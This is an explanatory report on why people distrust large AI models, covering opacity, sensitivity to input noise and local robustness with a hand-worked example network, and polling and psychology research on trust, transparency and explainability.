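# Distrust of Large AI Models: Opacity, Sensitivity to Noise, and Formal Verification as a Response

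## Black boxes, noise and trust: the basic ideas

Distrust of large AI models is the unwillingness of people and organisations to rely on systems such as chatbots, medical image classifiers and driving software. These systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions that get their behaviour from training on data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Many engineers and policymakers attribute the distrust to two technical facts. Nobody can tell by inspecting a network why it gives a particular answer, which makes it a black box. Small changes to an input, whether accidental or chosen by an attacker, can also change the answer.

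The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* argues that technologists often cannot say why a model produced a specific output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and makes advanced AI hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. The plan separately lists "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology" among the causes of slow adoption in healthcare, along with complex regulation and missing standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites a 2021 warning from the bipartisan US National Security Commission on AI that if AI systems are unpredictable in harmful ways, leaders will not adopt them and the public will not support them. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, argues that opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes finance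 and safety-critical work because developers cannot set firm limits on what a model might do.

All three documents argue for more research into the inner workings of models, and Amodei adds that his company hopes to gain a commercial advantage from it. They assert a link between opacity and reluctance without measuring it. Engineers disagree about whether opacity leads to too little trust or too much. According to *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* (2026), a paper on industrial defect detection, a black box that cannot flag its own errors leaves its users with no choice but to "blindly trust" it. Opinion polls and experiments have to establish whether people distrust networks for being opaque and fragile, because studying the networks themselves cannot.

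### A neural network small enough to work by hand

A neural network passes numbers through layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a simple non-linear step. The most common step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max(0, x), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative number into 0. Without a non-linear step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Training sets the weights and biases, which are called the network's parameters.

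Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and two outputs. All the biases are 0. Suppose that the inputs x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and that the network has to say whether the pair forms an edge from dark to light. With the survey's weights, the hidden layers compute:

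- h₁ = max(0, 4x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, −2x₂)
- h₃ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂)
- g₁ = max(0, 2h₁ − 7h₂ + h₃)
- g₂ = max(0, 3h₁ + 6h₂ − 5h₃)
- g₃ = max(0, −h₁ + 4h₂ + 9h₃)

The survey doesn't specify the output weights, so this example uses 2g₁ + g₂ as the score for "no edge" and g₃ as the score for "edge". The network outputs the label with the higher score. A black pixel beside a white one is the input (0, 1). It gives h = (1, 0, 1) and then g = (3, 0, 8), so the network outputs "edge", which scores 8 against 6 for "no edge".

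Every step of that calculation is visible, but it contains nothing a person would call a reason. The weight −7 has no effect despite its size, because it multiplies h₂, which is 0 for every possible brightness. The 9 in the last line matters a lot, but it multiplies a mixture of both pixels, and other mixtures can offset the result. Nobody chose these numbers to stand for anything. In a trained network, they are the values that made the errors on the training data small.

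With 21 weights, a patient reader can trace which ones matter. Large models have billions of parameters or more, and looking inside one reveals, in Amodei's words, "vast matrices of billions of numbers". Researchers at Anthropic hoped that single neurons in language models would stand for single concepts. Some did, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. A network is called opaque, or a black box, when an observer can see what goes in and what comes out, and may even have a full copy of the parameters, but cannot tell from its workings why it produced a given output.

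### Perturbations and local robustness

Lightening the black pixel slightly, from 0 to 0.1, changes the network's answer from "edge" to "no edge". The scores become 6.7 for "edge" and 7.4 for "no edge", although a person would still see a dark pixel beside a light one.

A perturbation is a change to an input that should leave the correct answer the same. Natural perturbations arise without an attacker, from things like blur, poor light, sensor noise or typing errors. Adversarial perturbations are made by someone who searches, usually with an optimisation program, for a change that makes the model fail. The two can look identical. Huang and colleagues' survey reproduces a case in which two misspelt words in a medical record switched a text classifier's verdict from "positive" to "negative". An attacker could plant such misspellings, but they are also very common in medical records, according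 to the survey. The survey also includes a photograph of a traffic light in which a change to one pixel led a state-of-the-art network to confuse red with green. A camera fault could in principle alter the same pixel, but this is unlikely, so a successful attack proves that a failure exists without showing how often it will happen by accident.

Local robustness rules out such failures near a given input. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε (epsilon), if it gives the same answer for every input within ε of x. For images, ε is usually the largest change allowed to any one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether the edge detector is locally robust at (0, 1) depends on ε. If x₁ rises from 0 by a small amount t and x₂ falls from 1 by a small amount s, the lead of "edge" over "no edge" is 2 − 27t − 2s. If neither pixel may move by more than 0.05, the lead never falls below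 0.55, so the network is locally robust there for ε = 0.05. It is not for ε = 0.1, as the flipped answer showed. Formal verification automates this reasoning and applies it to much larger networks.

This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of "robust". It covers only one input and its surroundings, so a network that is robust at one photograph may not be robust at the next. It also does not require the answer to be right. A network that labels a red light green, and keeps doing so under every small change, is locally robust at that input. The definition also depends on how distance is measured. Hardly anyone would notice a single pixel turning from black to white, but this is the largest possible change by the measure above and the smallest by a count of altered pixels. Text has no brightness scale, so researchers need another measure, such as the number of words or letters that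 differ. In each case, they assume that inputs within the chosen distance should get the same answer.

### Trust, distrust and trustworthiness

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which engineers often treat as the same thing. Actual trustworthiness consists of the objective characteristics that make a system worthy of trust. Perceived trustworthiness is a person's impression of those characteristics, which may be wrong. Trust is an attitude, the willingness to rely on something when the outcome is uncertain. Trusting behaviour is what the person then does, such as using the tool, handing over a task or following the advice.

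In the standard psychological model, each of these leads to the next, but the review collects cases where that doesn't happen. Some people report that they trust an AI system and still do not use it. In one cross-cultural study, which had not yet been peer reviewed, participants reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their minds about equally in response to both. Researchers therefore cannot reliably infer trust from usage figures or predict what people will do from the distrust they report.

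The review's list of terms does not include distrust, which can be defined as an unwillingness to rely on a system because one expects it to fail or do harm. This is more than an absence of trust, since someone who has never heard of a system neither trusts nor distrusts it. People may also expect harm from a system that works as intended. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from trust in its morality. They give the example of autonomous weapons, which might be more efficient than soldiers, but whose use in military strikes people strongly distrust, largely because they see the weapons as less moral. People might have the same objection to a weapon that noise could not confuse and that explained every decision.

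Some philosophers argue that it is a mistake to speak of trusting a machine. They hold that trust belongs between people because it depends on good will or on a response to obligations, while a machine, like a chair, can only be relied on. This objection matters little here because this report uses "trust" to mean willingness to rely.

The more important idea is calibrated trust, which means trust that matches how reliable the system is. By that standard, distrust is sometimes right. If changing one pixel can make a traffic-light detector fail, a driver is right not to depend on it, and a campaign that made the driver trust it more would do harm. The review cites studies of people trusting AI too much when making financial decisions and identifying enemy combatants. So a finding that people distrust AI does not by itself show that they are mistaken.

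### Who has something to lose

The parties deciding whether to rely on a model face different losses, and what reassures one may mean little to another.

Users are the people who act on a model's output, such as a doctor who uses an image classifier. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) describes a classifier that labeled a harmless skin lesion malignant after noise was added to the image. A doctor who accepts such a label may treat the patient needlessly, but ignoring the classifier altogether means losing any help it could have offered.

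People subject to decisions, such as loan applicants, usually have no say in whether a model is used. They can lose a loan or a job without learning why, which makes the decision hard to contest, so they have reason to object to opacity even when the model is accurate. Amodei notes that lenders must by law be able to explain mortgage decisions, which makes opacity a legal barrier there regardless of whether people trust the model.

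Buyers are the companies and public bodies that pay for a system and are responsible for what it does. They could lose their investment and may also have to pay for any damage the system causes. Insurance used to cover part of that risk without much discussion. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026), a law firm's briefing for policyholders, finds that many traditional policies still cover AI-related losses, but that insurers are introducing exclusions specific to AI.

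The insurer Mosaic covers some software with AI features but has declined to underwrite the risks of large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots. Dennis Bertram, its head of cyber insurance for Europe, told the *Financial Times* that AI was "too much of a black box", according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. Mosaic is acting on distrust and giving opacity as the reason, which is less common than one might expect.

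Opacity may be only part of the reason for insurers' wider retreat from AI. TechRepublic's *Insurers Get Risk Averse With AI Coverage* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the American insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were seeking regulators' approval to limit their exposure to claims over AI. Their reasons, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, included liability claims that could run into billions of dollars and, in AIG's filing, the likelihood that such a far-reaching technology would generate more claims. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to AI "in any form", including simple models that anyone can read. AIG said it had no current plans to apply its exclusions. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that insurers still struggle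 to price AI risks. Opacity plausibly makes pricing harder, but so would a short claims history, even for a model whose workings were perfectly clear.

Regulators risk their authority and the public's safety if they approve a system that later fails. If they refuse a good one, the public loses its benefits. Unlike the other parties, regulators can demand evidence before anyone uses a system.

### The engineering version of the claim

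Huang and colleagues, whose survey covers 202 papers, take that last relationship as their model and put it in a formula:

Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation

The terms "certification" and "explanation" are borrowed from industries such as aviation and car making. For certification, the manufacturer demonstrates to an authority, such as the European aviation regulator, that a product meets a set of requirements before it goes into use. Explanation continues throughout the product's life. A manual describes the behaviour users should expect, and when something unexpected happens, investigators find out why and write a formal report.

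Certification and explanation correspond to the two technical complaints, sensitivity to noise and opacity. The survey treats robustness to perturbations as an important requirement in certifying a neural network, while explanation addresses the black box. Formal verification supports certification by providing evidence that an authority could accept. A proof is not itself a certificate, since somebody still has to decide which properties a product must have. Wing names many that the formula does not mention, including fairness and privacy, and points out that some, such as transparency, may be hard to define exactly. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) extends the verification approach to chatbots and lists factual and reasoning errors among their inherent faults. A chatbot can make such errors without any perturbation, so for these systems resistance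 to noise covers a smaller part of what users have reason to fear.

The formula's meaning for distrust depends on how one reads the survey's next sentence, in which a user "is able to trust" a system that has a certificate and whose behaviour can be explained. If "able" means "entitled", the sentence is a reasonable proposal about what counts as good evidence. Wing goes further and describes formal verification as an approach to "building end-user trust". This is a prediction about people, and it assumes that they will trust a system that deserves it.

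Everett and colleagues reject that assumption. They argue that engineers can make a system safe and reliable but cannot program trust into it, because trust depends on the impression people form, often quickly and from slight cues. To trust a system because of its certificate, a user would have to hear of the certificate, believe the authority that issued it, and care about the property it covers. The review therefore advises policymakers not to assume that the public will trust an AI system because it has been certified.

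## What surveys show about distrust and its reasons

Opinion polls are the main evidence of how many people distrust AI and why. A headline about "trust in AI" may refer to trust in the companies that use it, the information it produces or the governments that regulate it, and people answer differently about each.

### How many people distrust AI

Bentley University and the polling company Gallup have surveyed American adults about business and AI every year since 2023. They ask, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (Bentley University, *Business in Society Report 2026*, 2026). People can answer a lot, some, not much or not at all. The results below come from Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gallup (2025) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The sample sizes for 2023 and 2026 come from Bentley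 University's *Business in Society Report* and Gallup (2026).

| Survey | Adults | Trust businesses a lot or some | AI does more harm than good | AI will reduce US jobs over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5,458 | 21% | 40% | 75% |
| 29 April–6 May 2024 | 5,835 | 23% | 31% | 75% |
| 5–12 May 2025 | 3,007 | 31% | 31% | 73% |
| 4–11 May 2026 | 3,270 | 27% | 39% | 79% |

Trust rose by ten points in two years and then fell by four. Gallup calls the fall slight, and trust is still higher than in 2023 or 2024. Opinion of AI's overall effect worsened more, almost returning to its 2023 level. The change was sharpest among adults under 30. In one year, the share with at least some trust in businesses fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none at all rose from 29% to 41%.

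For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 American adults between 19 and 23 March 2026 and asked how much of the time they thought they could trust information generated by AI. Only 3% said almost all of the time, 18% said most of the time, 49% said only some of the time and 27% said hardly ever, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The Hill's *Many Americans share mistrust of artificial intelligence* gives the answers from Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, in the same order, as 4%, 18%, 51% and 24%. Both polls used the same wording, according to the trend sheet from Quinnipiac University (2026), so trust in AI's output had hardly changed. Between the two polls, the share of people who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

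Not everyone who trusts AI "only some of the time" is distrustful. Language models do make things up. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), cites a test in which 15 leading models added false information to 1.8% to 5.4% of their summaries of news articles. Models did much worse on harder questions of fact. Someone who checks what a chatbot says before relying on it may have the calibrated trust described in the previous section. The Hill reports that Quinnipiac's pollsters called the 2025 result reassuring.

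The share of people who expect harm depends heavily on the answers they can choose from. Gallup offers "equal amounts of harm and good", which 52% chose in 2026, while 39% said more harm. Quinnipiac reports no such middle answer, and 55% of its respondents expected more harm. In AP-NORC (2026), a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published in September, 52% of adults expected more harm than good to society over the next decade, and 14% expected more good than harm. Read as a trend, these figures would show a jump in pessimism between May and September that may come entirely from the wording.

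The public relations firm Edelman measures trust in institutions for its yearly Trust Barometer. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports from its results that trust in technology companies fell by 3 points worldwide going into 2026. Trust was about 30 points lower in the United States than in China, and the gap was larger for AI companies. Jones's short report does not give the sample or the question wording, and she warns that China's high figures come from a country with tight control of information and a limited free press.

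### The same technology in different countries

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. According to the public opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 59% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, but 52% said the products made them nervous. Southeast Asians were among the most optimistic, while North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous.

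Trust in AI at work also varies by country. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, and 53% of employees said they trusted AI for work. The figure was between 40% and 48% in most North American and European countries, and much higher in India, China and Nigeria. The online survey's Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than the country's population, but the differences between countries held after the researchers controlled for age and education.

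Purely technical explanations of distrust do not easily account for these differences. Neural networks are as opaque and as sensitive to noise in Singapore as in the United States. These faults might explain some unease that all countries share, but they cannot by themselves explain why people in one country are far more uneasy than people in another. Local conditions might still make the same faults matter more in some countries. For example, a chatbot that works best in English will make more mistakes for people who use another language. But that would lead to less trust outside the English-speaking world, and the surveys found roughly the opposite.

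### The reasons people give

Quinnipiac's release gives people's reasons only for their views on building data centres, which opponents mostly objected to because of electricity costs and water use. We can only infer why people distrust AI itself from their answers to other questions. The table lists six possible reasons and the closest question pollsters asked for each. The result on whose interests AI serves is also from Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, as reported in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

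| Possible reason | Closest question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Will AI reduce the number of US jobs over ten years? (Gallup, 2026) | 79% yes |
| Errors | How often can you trust information from AI? (Quinnipiac University, 2026) | 76% only some of the time or hardly ever |
| Distrust of the companies | Do the organisations leading AI represent your interests? (The Decoder, 2026) | 5% yes, 47% no |
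| Misuse | What should the government do about AI-generated images and audio in political adverts? (Quinnipiac University, 2026) | 38% ban them, 45% require disclosure |
| Privacy | Do you trust companies that use AI to protect your personal data? (Ipsos in 30 countries, 2025, from Stanford HAI) | 48% yes |
| Opacity | Do businesses do enough to be transparent about their use of AI? (Quinnipiac University, 2026) | 76% no |

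Respondents could call AI unreliable, but none of these questions let them object that nobody can explain its answers or that small changes in the input can alter them. The question in the last row is only about what businesses disclose. Someone who hardly ever trusts information from AI may be thinking of invented facts, political bias, a bad experience with a chatbot, or an answer that changed because of a typing error, and the question doesn't distinguish between these reasons. The polls therefore cannot show whether people distrust AI for the two technical reasons that engineers and policymakers give.

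People agree most widely that AI will reduce jobs, but many who expect this still view AI favorably. In Gallup's 2024 survey, 59% of those who thought AI did more good than harm expected it to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 88% of those who thought it did more harm. The two groups differed more in their trust of businesses: 55% of those who saw more harm did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly, compared with 16% of those who saw more good. This doesn't show which opinion came first, since people who dislike AI for some other reason may think worse of the companies that use it.

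Doubt about AI's answers and worry about its effects often do not go together. In a Quinnipiac poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were both more trusting of its information and more worried about it than people who said they knew hardly anything. Of the first group, 25% trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time and 50% were very concerned about AI, compared with 12% and 31% of the second. Only 14% of the sample claimed a great deal of knowledge, so that group's figures are less certain than those for the full sample. Gallup found in 2024 that people with more knowledge of AI were generally less concerned, so the link between knowledge and worry may not be stable.

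Age shows a similar split. Americans born between 1997 and 2008 were more likely than those born before 1965 to trust AI's information, yet they were the most pessimistic age group about jobs. In AP-NORC's survey, too, about half of adults expected AI to harm society on balance, even though confidence in AI-generated information had improved. If errors were the main cause of people's pessimism, one would expect pessimism to fall as confidence rose.

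Gallup found a similar pattern when it asked about competence. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now thought AI was about as good as a person. Over the same three years, the share who thought AI did more harm than good went from 40% to 39%, so people's overall view of AI hardly improved even though they thought better of its abilities.

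Quinnipiac also asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, and then asked whose reading they would want to rely on. Of those asked, 81% chose a combination of AI and a human, 14% only the human, and 3% only the AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, takes this as a sign of distrust. That seems right for the 14%, who turned down the more accurate reader, unless they didn't believe the premise. The 81% may just have thought that two readers would catch more than one would, which is a reasonable view of a tool that is better on average but still makes mistakes.

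AI experts know more than the public about the opacity of AI models, but they are more optimistic about AI's effects on medicine and work. If opacity were the main cause of distrust, we would expect the opposite. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024, choosing the experts from authors and presenters at AI conferences. According to Stanford HAI, 84% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of the public. For how people do their jobs, the figures were 73% and 23%. The experts' careers depend on AI, which may make them too hopeful, and expecting a good effect is not the same as trusting a particular system. Still, knowing that networks are black boxes clearly does not have to make a person pessimistic about them. On elections, where the likely worry is what people will do with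 AI, only 11% of the experts and 9% of the public expected a positive effect.

### What people mean by transparency

The poll result that comes closest to supporting the black-box explanation is from Gallup's 2024 survey. Bentley University's *Americans don't trust the way businesses use AI* reports that 57% of Americans would be less concerned if businesses were transparent about how they use AI. This finding concerns disclosure by businesses and does not necessarily show public demand for AI that explains itself.

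Gallup's question was narrower than Bentley's summary of it. Gallup gave people a list of actions that businesses could take and asked which would most reduce concerns about AI. Most people (57%) chose being transparent about how AI "is being used in business practices", and no other action drew more than 34%. Bentley presents that choice as a forecast of how people would feel, but someone who expected none of the actions to help much could still have picked transparency as the best of them.

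The transparency in Gallup's question also concerns how companies use AI, not whether people can understand the model. A company could tell every job applicant that a neural network sorts the applications, what data it looks at and who checks the results, and still be unable to say why the network rejected a particular applicant. It would have met the demand in Gallup's question even though its model is a black box. A company that secretly used a short scoring formula would not have met that demand, even if anyone could follow the formula.

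Stanford HAI's report distinguishes transparency from explainability. It defines transparency as disclosing that an AI system is in use, along with its purpose, scope and general functioning, and explainability as the ability to give an understandable reason for a particular output. The polls provide plenty of evidence that people want transparency. In Ipsos's survey, 79% of people agreed that products and services should have to disclose their use of AI, and 76% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought businesses were doing too little to be transparent about it. A company could satisfy both groups without researching how models work internally. Experiments can test whether explaining an output increases trust in the system by comparing people who receive an explanation with people who don't.

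### What companies worry about

Companies have to answer for what their systems do, so they might be expected to care more than the public about explanations. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders in several regions, excluding China, in 2024 and 2025 and asked which of a list of AI risks they considered relevant. McKinsey sells advice on managing these risks, so it has a reason to make them look large, but less reason to favour one over another. The order of the risks is therefore probably more reliable than the percentage of leaders who chose each one.

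| Risk | Relevant in 2024 | Relevant in 2025 | Actively mitigated in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60% | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 66% | 72% | 61% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 63% | 53% |
| Explainability | 40% | 36% | 23% |

Explainability ranked eighth out of 15 risks in 2025, behind risks including privacy, intellectual property, unintended actions by AI systems and damage to the organisation's reputation. Concern about explainability also fell in a year when concern about inaccuracy rose by 14 points. On this evidence, the insurer Mosaic, which said it refused to cover language models because they are black boxes, is not typical of companies.

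Opacity may matter more than its place on the list suggests. An inaccurate answer is more dangerous when nobody can tell from the model's workings that it is wrong, and a lender that cannot explain why it refused a loan may report this as a regulatory compliance problem. Respondents could say only whether a risk was relevant, and a company may consider a risk relevant, guard against it and still use AI. The results therefore show which risks managers pay attention to, but not how many managers avoided AI because of them.

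The survey is even less informative about noise, because it has no separate item for robustness to perturbations, on which most work in formal verification concentrates. The inaccuracy item covers any wrong answer, including one that a chatbot gives to a clear question. The cybersecurity item could cover an attacker who alters an image to deceive a classifier, but also stolen passwords and leaked data.

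Stanford HAI and McKinsey came closer to measuring reluctance when they asked what was stopping organisations from making full use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Security and risk concerns were an obstacle for 62%, compared with 38% each for technical limitations and regulatory uncertainty, and 36% for gaps in the tools for controlling AI responsibly. A third mentioned tight budgets, and nearly as many doubted the business value. The list of obstacles did not include being unable to explain what an agent does. Managers are therefore holding back partly because of risk, as the engineering account of distrust predicts, but "security and risk" is too broad a category to show that they are worried about opacity or noise.

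### Distrust of institutions

A rival explanation is that people mainly distrust the institutions behind AI. According to an essay in IPS Journal, most people cannot assess safety claims about machine learning, just as they cannot assess a vaccine trial. They judge a technology by whether they think it is safe, useful to society and responsibly managed, and by how much they trust the companies that sell it and the authorities that regulate it.

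The essay compares AI with genetically modified food and vaccines. In the early 1990s the public had high confidence in biotechnology, but by 2020 only 27% of Americans believed genetically modified food was safe. In a survey by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, about 88% of scientists thought it was. The share of Americans who considered vaccination extremely important fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024. The essay attributes this decline more to falling trust in institutions than to new evidence about vaccines. Many sceptics believed that drug companies put profit before safety, that industry had captured the regulators and that nobody was honest about side effects. If AI follows the same course, proving that a model is safe will not be enough to secure public confidence, because vaccines and modified food lost it despite strong scientific support.

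American polls fit this explanation quite well. The share of people who see business as a positive force rose for several years, then fell from 65% in 2025 to 61% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also rose until 2025 and then fell by four points. From 2025 to 2026, the share who did not trust the federal government to act in society's interest rose from 69% to 74%. Edelman found that trust fell in nearly every kind of institution, including education and healthcare, and not only in technology companies. In Ipsos's survey, 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country, compared with 54% across all countries and 81% in Singapore. The shares were highest in the Southeast Asian countries, which were also among the most optimistic about AI.

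These attitudes move together, but a general change of mood could produce the same pattern without distrust of institutions causing distrust of AI. The figures are also sensitive to wording. When Pew asked Americans in spring 2025 whether they trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, 44% said yes, compared with the 31% that Ipsos found with the word "responsibly". The essay names South Korea and Sweden as countries where people are excited about AI and trust their government, but in Ipsos's survey only 46% in each trusted the government to regulate AI, which was below the average.

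General distrust of business does not fully explain distrust of AI. In the 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey, 41% of Americans trusted businesses to act in society's best interest, but only 27% trusted them to use AI responsibly. The questions differ, so the 14-point gap is not an exact measure, but it suggests that something about AI itself makes people warier of companies that use it. Opacity, errors and the threat to jobs could all contribute.

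The comparison with vaccines and modified food also has a weakness. The essay cites them as cases where the public lost confidence in products that scientists considered safe, but there is no equivalent body of evidence that AI products are safe in general. The essay itself accepts that fears about jobs and the power of technology companies are "not unfounded".

Differences between political parties suggest that distrust of institutions explains people's worry about AI better than their doubts about its answers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, but 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans trusted its information most or almost all of the time. Political loyalty, which shapes people's views of government and business, is related to how much they worry about AI but apparently not to whether they believe what it tells them. People may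 well form their doubts about AI's answers by using it.

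## How opacity leads to distrust, and when it does not

None of the pollsters in the previous section asked people whether they distrust AI because nobody can explain its answers. Psychologists have come closer to that question with experiments in which they hold a system's accuracy fixed and ask how much an explanation would still matter. Whether anyone could supply that explanation depends on why the system is opaque.

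### Three sources of opacity

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) gives three reasons why people who receive an algorithm's output may have no idea how it was produced. A company or government may be concealing how the system works, or the people may lack the technical knowledge to follow it. The system may also be too complex for anyone to follow, because training adjusts a huge number of variables at once, which human reasoning does not do. The sociologist Jenna Burrell drew the same distinction in 2016.

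Publishing a model's weights would remove part of the secrecy. Outsiders could run the model on inputs they chose and look for failures without the developer's permission. They still would not know what data the developer trained it on, or how a company uses its output, such as whether a person reviews the job applications the model rejects.

Publishing a model would not help people who lack the expertise to understand it. Most loan applicants could not make sense of a file of weights, and many would struggle with a short scoring formula. They would need an expert to interpret it for them, and the complexity of a large network would make that hard even for an expert. The first section showed all 21 of the edge detector's weights, but they did not provide a reason for its output.

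Interpretability researchers try to reduce the opacity that comes from complexity. In his 2025 essay, Amodei reported that Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million "features" in one of its mid-sized language models. A feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that tends to correspond to a concept people recognise. He estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the researchers had probably found at most 3% of them. They had also traced a few of the steps by which one feature activates another. For example, when someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Texas became active and helped activate the one for Austin.

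Anthropic aimed to have methods by 2027 that could reliably detect most problems in a model. In 2026, researchers could explain parts of some answers but could not fully explain why a large language model produced a particular one. Users can ask a chatbot for its reasons, but the same network generates the reply, which may not describe the calculation behind the first answer.

### Why opacity gives people a reason to hold back

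Suppose a hospital buys a network that detects a lung disease in chest scans and is right 95% of the time on the developer's test images. Many of the diseased patients in the training data came from one clinic, whose scanner leaves a faint mark in the corner of each image. The network may have learned to look for the mark. On test images from the same clinics, it could score as well as a network that had learned to recognise diseased tissue. A doctor who could read the network's reasons would spot the problem, but the score alone is not enough to tell whether the network relies on the tissue or the mark.

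That doctor also cannot predict the next failure. Anyone who knew about the mark would know not to rely on the network for scans from other machines, but for this doctor any unfamiliar case might go wrong. Further testing helps only with the kinds of case that the testers think to include. The doctor can safely check every result by hand, but that gives up most of the time the network was supposed to save.

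Opacity also makes decisions hard to contest. A rejected loan applicant can't do much with only a score, but if the bank gives her a reason, she can dispute it, for example by showing that the bank has the wrong figure for her income.

The last difficulty is assigning blame. If a patient comes to harm, the doctor, the hospital and the developer can each blame a model that none of them understands. Hatherley and colleagues note that some writers fear this would weaken both legal liability and the responsibility that doctors accept for mistakes. People can also use complexity as an excuse when the algorithm is simple. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from the Covid-19 pandemic in which administrators received priority for vaccines over frontline healthcare workers. The officials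 responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. The formula was opaque only because it was secret, so publishing it would have ended the excuse.

All four difficulties are good reasons for caution, but there is little evidence that people act on them. Nussberger and colleagues cite reports of doctors who rejected AI systems because they could not see how the systems worked. They also cite an experiment with a program that recommended jokes. People who saw the program as opaque avoided relying on it, even when they knew that it picked jokes more accurately than humans did. A bad joke does little harm, so the experiment shows that opacity can put people off even when none of the four difficulties matters much, but it doesn't show how they would behave with a medical scan.

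### How much people value an explanation

Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 non-experts in AI from the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first study, they told participants that an AI system is explainable if its decisions "can be explained in non-technical terms". They then asked how important it was for the AI in a given application to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". This wording separates the desire for explanations from the desire for accuracy. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (not at all important) through 3 (moderately important) to 5 (extremely important).

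| Study | Participants | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 170, US | Rate the importance of explainability in 20 applications | Median of 4 |
| 1B | 258, US, representative | Rate applications again, with "understandable" in place of "explainable" | Mean of 3.70 |
| 1C | 246, UK, representative | Same as 1B | Mean of 3.68 |
| 2 | 84, US | Rate five applications, each with high or low stakes and scarcity | 0.85 points higher for high stakes, 0.49 for high scarcity |
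| 3A | 261, US, representative | Rate the same five for systems with 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy | Mean of at least 3.72 at every level |
| 3B | 112, US | Choose a point between full accuracy and full explainability | Mean of −0.36, on the side of accuracy |
| 3C | 1,344, US, representative | Same choice, but each person sees only one level of stakes and scarcity | Mean of −0.32, on the side of accuracy |

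In study 1A, half of the participants read about systems that advise a person and half about systems that decide on a person's behalf. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Ratings varied much more by application, with a median of 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures.

The researchers suspected that people want explanations most when a decision has high stakes or allocates something scarce. In studies 1B and 1C, ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes applications than for low-stakes ones, and almost 0.6 points higher for those that allocate scarce resources. But almost every application that involved scarcity also had high stakes, so these studies could not separate the two effects. Study 2 varied stakes and scarcity independently in descriptions of five decisions: who gets a vaccine, where first responders go after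 a hurricane, which insurance claims to pay, whom to hire, and which standby passengers get a seat. High stakes and scarcity each raised the ratings, by 0.33 and 0.19 standard deviations respectively, which are small effects by the usual standards of psychology.

In study 3A, participants rated explainability as only slightly less important for more accurate systems, and even at 90% accuracy the average rating was well above "moderately important".

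In studies 3B and 3C, participants had to trade accuracy against explainability by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. On average they preferred accuracy, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions under which participants in study 2 had valued explanations most. In study 3B, high stakes moved the average a further 0.42 points towards accuracy, and high scarcity moved it 0.30. In study 3C, where participants did not see the versions side by side, the shifts were 0.28 and 0.15, which Nussberger and colleagues call extremely small effects.

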